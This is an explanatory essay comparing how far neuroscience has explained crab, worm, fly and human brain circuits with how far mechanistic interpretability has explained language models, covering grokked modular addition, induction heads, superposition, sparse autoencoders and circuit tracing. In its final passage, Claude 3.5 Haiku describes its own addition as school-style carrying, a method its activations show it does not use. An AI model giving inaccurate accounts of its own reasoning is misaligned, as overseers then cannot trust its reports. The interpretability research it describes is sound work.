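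Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, investigated how precisely the circuit's properties have to be set. They simulated a simplified circuit with one pacemaker, one LP and one PY cell. They used five or six versions of each cell, which differed in their ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane), and five or six strengths for each of seven synapses. Combining these gave 20.25 million circuits. About 450,000 of them, or 2.2 per cent, produced a rhythm with realistic timing. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms but very different synapses and ion channels.

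Real crabs vary too. When biologists measured ion channels in the same identifiable neuron in different crabs, the amounts differed two- to fourfold.

A model built from the averages of several animals can be wrong even if every measurement was accurate. Suppose a crab's rhythm is right only when two strengths multiply to 4. One healthy crab has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. A model that averages them has strengths of 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so it produces the wrong rhythm.

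In Marr's terms, crabs share an algorithm but differ in its implementation. When researchers warm the ganglion far enough, these differences make the rhythm break down in different ways in different crabs, even those whose rhythms looked alike in the cold. Explaining why a particular crab's rhythm failed would require measurements from that crab that nobody can infer from its normal rhythm.

### The worm's wiring diagram

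The 1986 map of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans* showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The work took 15 years, and the team traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

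The map had some faults. The team had combined sections from several worms, and in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) still found the published diagrams inaccurate and incomplete. Worms also differ more than people often assume. Their neurons mostly touch each other in the same places, but up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

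Even a perfect map of the worm's connections would have left out much of what a simulation needs, such as whether each connection excites or inhibits. Two neurons that excite each other become active together, but if they inhibit each other, the more active one silences the other. The worm's modellers also lacked measurements of most of its ion channels, and few of its neurons fire the all-or-nothing pulses that simple models assume. Many neurons also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with.

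In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow when active. They held each worm still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to half a second, while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning that activating one cell reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through intermediate cells.

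The researchers then predicted the same responses from the wiring diagram, using estimates of which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² below zero). Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the data helped only somewhat.

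Part of the gap comes from signals outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses better than those of normal worms, though still poorly. Some neuropeptide signals took less than a second, as fast as many would expect of a synapse. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. However, the worms were immobilized and less active than normal ones, and their responses varied from trial to trial, so the atlas may not hold for a crawling worm.

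Simulations have improved but remain partial. BAAIWorm (2024) models 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It can zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders adjusted the properties of the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings, so the connectome alone did not determine the behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the nervous system. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulation with all 302 neurons. In February 2026 it published a roadmap for extending this to a complete 959-cell animal, but most of its design documents were still drafts (OpenWorm, 2026).

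Biologists understand the worm better than they understand any other animal in the structure sense. They also have a good start on the construction sense, because they have traced every cell division from the egg to the adult. They understand some of its behaviours in the algorithm sense. For example, a worm finds salt by comparing the concentration now with that of a few seconds ago. It becomes more likely to turn sharply if the concentration is falling and tends to keep going if it is rising. One sensory neuron responds to rises in salt, and its partner on the other side of the head responds to falls. The worm can therefore move towards the salt without representing where it is.

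### A compass in the fly's brain

One of the best-explained circuits in any brain tracks the direction a fruit fly is facing. Its main cells, the compass neurons, form a ring in a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* divides the ring into 16 wedges. At any moment a group of neighbouring wedges is active, forming a "bump" about 80 degrees wide. When the fly turns, the bump moves around the ring, and it stays in place when the fly stops, even in the dark.

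The ring holds the bump in place because nearby neurons excite each other while inhibition spreads around the whole ring. In a simple model, the activity r at angle θ follows

τ dr(θ)/dt = −r(θ) + [Σ w(θ − θ′) r(θ′) + I]₊

w(Δ) = −J₀ + J₁ cos Δ, with J₁ > J₀ > 0

Here the sum runs over the angles θ′ of all the neurons, τ determines how quickly activity changes, I is a constant input, and the bracket turns negative totals into zero. The connection strength w is positive between neurons at similar angles and negative between neurons on opposite sides, so an active group sustains its own activity and suppresses the rest. Because w depends only on the difference between two angles, a bump of activity that can persist at one angle can persist at any other, and the circuit can therefore store any heading.

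*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes another set of cells, which move the bump and signal how fast the fly is turning. They receive a copy of the bump and send it back to the ring slightly displaced, clockwise from one half of the brain and anticlockwise from the other. While the fly walks straight, the two shifts cancel. When it turns, one half becomes more active, and the bump moves in the opposite direction to the body, as a compass needle moves relative to its case.

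The size of the shift follows from a little trigonometry. Suppose the bump peaks at φ and its input is roughly cos(θ − φ). The imbalance between the two halves adds a sideways term with strength a:

cos(θ − φ) + a sin(θ − φ) = √(1 + a²) cos(θ − φ − arctan a)

The input now peaks at φ + arctan a, which is 5.7 degrees further round if a is 0.1. The activity follows its input, and the process repeats from the new position. If a is proportional to the fly's turning speed, the bump moves faster when the fly turns faster, and its total movement records the total turn.

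Theorists had proposed ring networks decades earlier to explain cells in mammals that signal head direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has been able to measure the connections between those cells in mammals, but that in the fly both the activity and the wiring match the theory.

Researchers have also tested the theory by moving the bump. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons away from the existing bump. The old bump disappeared, and the new one stayed after the light went off, as the theory predicts for a circuit that can hold one bump at any angle. In *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017), Green, Adachi and colleagues moved the bump by stimulating the shifting cells. In 2019 Green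 and other colleagues moved the bump while a fly was walking in a steady direction, and the fly turned until the bump was back where it had been, which shows that the fly steers by the bump. Researchers therefore understand the compass in the structure, task and algorithm senses, and they can also control it.

### Simulating a whole fly

In 2024 scientists published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a simulation. Each neuron has a voltage v, which starts at v₀ = −52 millivolts, and an input g that fades with time:

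τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g
τₛ dg/dt = −g

In the model, when a neuron fires, it changes the synaptic input g of each cell it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The input rises if the firing neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its membrane voltage v rises above −45 millivolts. With the model's time constants of 20 milliseconds for v and 5 milliseconds for g, a single pulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. With fewer synapses, several pulses have to add up.

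The main test concerned the proboscis, which a fly extends to eat. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron in the model and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger extension, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but most types do not trigger extension, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do trigger it, with only one false positive.

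The wiring contributed to this result. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar-sensing neurons activated the proboscis in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them in the original. But the modellers chose the model's one adjustable number, 0.275, so that sugar would activate the proboscis, which makes the feeding circuit a slightly easier test than it looks.

The model's mistakes also show the limits of its simplifications. One type of neuron that triggers feeding in real flies probably does so by inhibiting a cell that inhibits another. The model can't reproduce this effect because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so there is no activity to inhibit. Another type seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

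The maps have since grown. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google figures quoted by Gil (2026) in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. Within a few days, programmers had connected the map to the video game *Doom*.

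A virtual animal that behaves convincingly may explain little about the real one. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of a virtual fly moving about. In its technical post, Eon Systems (2026) called the fly a work in progress. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the simulated brain only activated a few neurons for speed and steering, while separate software, already able to produce walking, moved the legs. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to control its legs. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 model and now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say the virtual fly was not a full copy.

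In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem by attaching the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the result walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the connectome cannot have contained instructions for walking. The artificial network had learned to produce the walking, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

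In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported an experiment in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated a female fly's connectome in a virtual body, using the 2024 model's settings without any training. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, it reached 18 per cent.

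The team wrote the steering rule by hand rather than deriving it from the wiring. The rule multiplies the difference in odour between left and right by a number from the simulated brain, which is positive for approach and negative for avoidance. In a simpler test, the fly reached none of three sources when the researchers removed the part of the brain that supplies this number, but reached all three when they then fixed the number at 1.44. So the connectome only had to supply a suitable positive number, and the rule determined which way to turn.

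Their tests outside the body are better evidence about the wiring. They checked 15 pathways with known effects in real flies, and 7 passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input. The main escape pathway failed because it relies partly on electrical connections missing from the map, and it worked once the researchers added them. Smell was also inaccurate, with any odour activating 68 per cent of the cells that normally encode odours sparsely, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The researchers could correct this by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent.

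Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. None of these simulated flies meets that standard for the whole animal. The Allen Institute article *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years. If they did this for a fly, they could stop the simulation and inspect it, but they might still have to work out the fly's algorithms one by one. The fly's compass is well explained because researchers already had a theory of it, which the connectome then helped to confirm.

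### Edges in visual cortex

In people and monkeys, the visual area V1 is far larger than a fly's whole brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges and bars at a particular angle. They called some of them simple cells. The standard model of a simple cell multiplies the brightness I at each point in a small patch of the image by a weight w and adds up the results:

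r = [Σ w(x, y) I(x, y)]₊

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) × cos(2πx/λ)

The cosine makes vertical stripes of positive and negative weights, spaced according to λ, and the exponential fades them out away from the centre. A bright vertical bar on the central positive stripe excites the cell. A horizontal bar or an evenly lit wall covers both positive and negative stripes, whose effects largely cancel.

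Complex cells, which Hubel and Wiesel also described, respond to a bar at the right angle almost anywhere in the patch. A model can do this with two striped filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the input is a striped pattern whose position corresponds to an angle φ, the filters give A cos φ and A sin φ. Squaring and adding them gives

(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A²

Moving the stripes changes φ but not the total, so the cell detects the stripes and ignores exactly where they are.

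There is also a plausible explanation of why V1 uses such filters. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to represent photographs of nature using as few active units as possible, and it developed striped filters much like those of simple cells. Cells of this kind would help an animal represent what it sees with few of them active at once, which explains them in the task sense.

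These models cover only part of V1, however. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, Olshausen and Field (2005) tried to estimate how much. They multiplied the share of neurons that experimenters had studied adequately, about 40 per cent, by the share of those neurons' activity that models could account for, also about 40 per cent. The product is 16 per cent, which leaves roughly 85 per cent unexplained. One reason was that experimenters tended to record from neurons that were easy to find and responded strongly, and to use bars and gratings as stimuli instead of natural scenes.

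It is clear what this estimate is a percentage of, which is not true of Marr's figure of 60 per cent for fly vision. But both factors are rough, and the estimate is more than twenty years old. Deep learning models now predict the responses of visual neurons much better than the models of 2005 did. They have increased the share of activity that scientists can predict more than the share they can explain in the algorithm sense.

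In 2025 the MICrONS project published data from a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut up the same tissue and reconstructed its wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Unusually, scientists knew both what many of the neurons responded to and which neurons they connected to.

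Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons that respond to similar stimuli are more likely to connect. This was partly because their fibres run close together, but the pattern held even among neurons whose fibres came equally close. It also held between different layers and areas. Another MICrONS team found that inhibitory neurons connect to particular types of target rather than to whatever is nearby.

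Such rules are a real advance in understanding, in the structure sense. They suggest that neurons with similar preferences strengthen one another's signals, but several different computations could use that arrangement. The map also covers only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, and people had checked the full tracing of only a small fraction of its neurons. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told The Transmitter (*Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*) that simple features that explain a neuron's responses get harder to find deeper in the visual system.

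### Language

Neuroscientists know roughly where the human brain processes language. In most people, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds to spoken and written sentences, and much less to arithmetic or music. Damage there can take away speech or comprehension while leaving much other thinking intact. As the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told The Transmitter, language and thought are separate in the brain. These findings provide understanding in the structure and task senses, though even the structure is known only coarsely.

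The algorithm the brain uses to understand sentences is harder to explain. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to represent two animals, an action, and which animal did it. "The cat chased the dog" contains the same words, so a brain that only activated the cells for each word could not tell the sentences apart. Kanwisher recalled that she used to tell students that how a bunch of neurons could hold the meaning of a sentence was a mystery beyond the cutting edge.

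Two studies offer clues about how the brain represents the meaning of language. In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, Frankland and Greene (2015) scanned people as they read sentences about one party acting on another. One small region carried information about who had acted, and a neighbouring region about who had been acted on. The brain may therefore have something like separate slots for the two roles. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of patients during brain surgery. Some neurons responded more to words from a particular category, such as food or animals. The responses depended on context, so they differed between "sun" and "son", which sound the same.

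Nobody knows how neurons represent who did what to whom in a sentence like "the dog chased the cat", or how they handle a sentence inside another sentence. Researchers have no formula for this like the one for the fly's compass, which gives the strength of a connection from the angle between two cells. According to one popular theory, the brain's language areas constantly predict the next word. It is supported partly by the finding that the activity of language models that do the same can be used to predict brain responses to sentences. Even if the theory is right, it describes only a task. Many different algorithms can predict words, so the brain's algorithm would still be unknown.

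Researchers can map a cat's visual cortex in detail, but they can't study language this way because no laboratory animal has it. They depend instead on scanners and on patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which peaks about five seconds after the neural activity that causes it. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a speaker says another dozen words in that time. Each measurement also pools the activity of many thousands of neurons.

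The wiring of the human brain is almost entirely unmapped at the level of synapses. The largest reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from one person. It contains about 16,000 identified neurons, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

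## What has been explained in language models

Nobody can explain how a commercial language model writes a paragraph. Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, but they can explain a smaller share of the model as models get larger and tasks more varied. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and activations to try to recover the algorithms it has learned.

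### Addition on a dial

The best-explained transformer does the kind of addition people do with hours on a clock. Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve. This is called addition modulo 12. It can also be done with angles. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

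Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. The main network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon memorized these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

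From the weights and activations, the researchers worked out that the network had learned to use dials. It converts the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with b. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two points:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the point for the sum. The output layer then scores every possible answer c:

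score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which here happens only if c is the right answer. The network uses five dials with different speeds (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With a single dial, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer only slightly less, 0.998, whereas with all five weighted equally the scores would be 5 and about 2.6.

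The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the formula by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70 per cent. When they removed the parts of the feed-forward activations that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. The account is a little less complete for individual units, since 433 of the 512 feed-forward units closely follow one frequency and the other 79 fit less well.

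Knowing the algorithm also helped explain the grokking, because Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. They found that the dial algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before performance on new sums improved. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, noise from the memorized solution was still spoiling the network's answers. The training rule included weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The dial algorithm needs smaller weights than memorizing does, so weight decay gradually removed the memorized solution. The researchers still had no general way to predict when performance would jump.

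This explanation covers nearly all the behaviour of a network that has roughly 230,000 weights and only does addition. It took extensive manual work, which Nanda and colleagues saw as an obstacle to explaining larger models the same way.

### The clock and the pizza

A transformer can also do this task with a different algorithm. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found similar networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock again. In general, adding the two points gives

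(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket on the right gives the direction of the midpoint, and the factor before it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the clock, this factor is zero, so the midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. A "pizza" network therefore has lower confidence in its answer when the numbers are nearly opposite, whereas a "clock" network's confidence is about the same for every sum. Using several dials makes up for this weakness in the pizza network, because two numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another.

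Small changes to a network's design or random starting values could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several imperfect versions side by side. So the hallway light problem, in which a perfect score doesn't show which algorithm produced it, also occurs in real trained transformers.

Later researchers found related methods in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model learned to add pictures of numbers with the same trigonometric identities. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three ordinary language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers on a helix, which works like several dials plus a ruler. The models add these numbers with a version of the clock method. However, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had described arithmetic in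 similar models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each recognize a simple pattern, such as a sum within a certain range. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same calculation, but nobody has combined them into a complete account.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Harriet Vane" and later repeats "Harriet", the head raises the probability that "Vane" comes next. The induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Vane" then carries a record that "Harriet" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Harriet", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "Vane" and copies it into the prediction.

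Induction heads also work on random sequences of tokens, so the model cannot be relying only on which words usually appear together in its training data. Zakai suspected that a model might handle the invented name Crevyzik by a procedure that applies to any name, and induction heads carry out a simple procedure of that kind.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads in two-layer models in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. The heads appeared early, during a short period in which the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the heads removed most of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the heads appeared at the same time as the ability improved.

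Later work found that induction heads explain less of what language models learn from their prompts than researchers first thought. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared them with "function vector" heads, which represent the task that a set of examples has in common, such as giving the opposite of a word. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, though many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. The induction head is still one of the best-explained parts of a language model.

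### Who got the drink

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a real language model, though very small by current standards. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how it does this. They repeatedly replaced one attention head's output with that head's output on a different sentence, and checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changed.

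They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. Another group uses this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Finally, "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. The algorithm is therefore to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

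Two of the 26 heads push against the right answer. Eight others are backups, which do little until researchers remove the main name movers and then do much of their work. Removing the main name movers therefore reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by only about 5 per cent. A researcher who ran only that ablation might have concluded that name movers hardly matter.

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over many similar sentences. To test whether the circuit was faithful, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the preference. To test whether it was minimal, they checked that every head in it made a difference in some situation.

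The test of completeness is stricter. If the circuit C contains everything in the whole model M that matters, then removing any set of heads K should have the same effect on both:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every K within C

A circuit that leaves out the backup heads could pass the faithfulness test, since the backups usually do little, but it would fail this one. Removing the name movers would disable the circuit but barely affect the model. There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sets K, so the researchers could try only some of them. Their circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for difficult cases, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, so the circuit was still incomplete.

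Other researchers have since automated much of the search for circuits and found that models reuse parts of them. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2023) compared this circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 with the one for naming the colour of an object, and found that about 78 per cent of the heads were the same. The work on Mary and John is therefore useful beyond that one sentence pattern, but it only partly explains how an old model chooses between two names.

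### Units that respond to unrelated things

These circuits rely mainly on attention heads, but most of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, whose units long seemed much harder to understand. One well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of units in a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median unit scored 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 per cent of the units it examined interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

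The leading explanation was superposition. A network may have more concepts to represent than it has units, and most concepts are absent from most texts, so it can share units between concepts that rarely occur together. For example, two units can represent three concepts by using three directions 120 degrees apart:

tree: (1, 0)  tax: (−½, √3/2)  tuba: (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer detects a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's own pair of numbers, adding the results and turning negative totals into zero. If the text is only about a tree, the total is 1 for "tree" and −½ for the others, so the layer detects only the tree. But if a tree and a tax occur together, each scores only ½. Sharing units reduces accuracy only slightly as long as such combinations are rare. A researcher who examined the second unit alone would find that it is positive for taxes, negative for tubas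 and has no obvious meaning.

The sparse autoencoders that Olah described are supposed to recover the original concepts from this mixture. They compute the features f from the activations x, and then rebuild the activations from the features:

f = [Ex + b]₊, x̂ = Df + d
minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

E and D are grids of weights, b and d are lists of constants, and the bracket again turns negative values into zero. The squared term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the other term penalizes using many features at once. With three features available, assigning one each to trees, taxes and tubas rebuilds the mixture with the lowest total penalty.

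Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) split 512 units of a one-layer model into about 4,000 features, most of which were much easier to interpret than the units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in activations at one middle layer. The list was far from complete, because Claude could name every London borough but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

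The method also has technical problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists several, including dead features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change if training starts from different random values. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs a team at Google DeepMind, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But he said simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

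### Back to single units

Some researchers now think the field gave up on individual units too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the circuit. He thinks the confusing units in the image network InceptionV1 came mostly from flaws in its design. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements, at least 99 per cent of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret.

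Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he treated each unit's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves had one main job and 7 per cent had two related ones, leaving 2 to 4 per cent that nobody yet understood. In many units, seemingly unrelated jobs may have developed from a single one. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the estimates preliminary, and they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

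Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by looking at what units add to a model's output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about a Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but in both cases the unit adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

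*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tests how much such descriptions can explain. AI agents wrote a short description of each unit studied in another Qwen model. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a unit that responds to Colorado, for example, rarely fires on random text. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a unit and replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description alone. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, but only in passages where the unit fires strongly.

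Tigges and colleagues also found that the model did not need most of its units at any given moment. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the relevant activations at each step, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, 21.5 per cent in the largest Gemma 3 model compared with 37.9 per cent in the smallest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many units for each token as the smallest. An explanation of one predicted word may therefore have far more parts in a large model than in a small one, even if every unit has a simple description.

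Despite these findings, superposition could still occur in some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models compress concepts this way in the vectors passed between layers, where space is scarcer, but not in the feed-forward units. If so, sparse autoencoders would still be useful for those vectors.

The rise from 1.7 per cent to about 90 per cent looks like a large improvement, though the two figures come from different models and use different standards. The progress is mainly in the structure sense of "understood". A complete list of what the units respond to would be like a fly connectome with every neuron well labelled. Researchers would still have to work out how thousands of units together produce a sentence.

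### Tracing a commercial model

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, a method meant to follow this joint work one prompt at a time. They train a large set of features to replace the feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the vector that enters one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and later ones. Swapping these features in for the original units gives a simplified copy of the model, called a replacement model.

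The copy is not accurate enough to use by itself. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. So for each prompt they want to explain, the researchers add corrections that make up the difference, and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. With the corrections and attention patterns fixed, the input to any feature t is a simple sum:

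input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + corrections

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its effect on t for this prompt. The researchers draw a diagram with arrows between the features, delete the weak arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand. Then they test the diagram by changing the same features in the original model. Because they copy the attention patterns instead of explaining them, the diagram cannot show why a head attended to one word rather than another.

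In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model took two steps and had not merely memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word.

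Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams left out most of what happened inside the model, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The share of Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour that anyone can explain is unknown and probably much smaller than a quarter, because the researchers chose the prompts, judged for themselves what was satisfying, and mostly studied short texts with one clear next word.

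### Two paths to 95

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining features for numbers near 36 and near 60 into a feature for a sum of about 92. The other works out the last digit, as features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

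The last-digit path computes only the last digit of the sum, so 6 and 9 give 5. The model also uses some of its addition features outside ordinary sums. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active on a list of journal citations that didn't mention addition, where the model could predict the year by adding a volume number ending in 6 to a starting year ending in 9.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the model's activations. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, while training separately shaped the weights it uses to add. Its incorrect answer need not have been an attempt to deceive.

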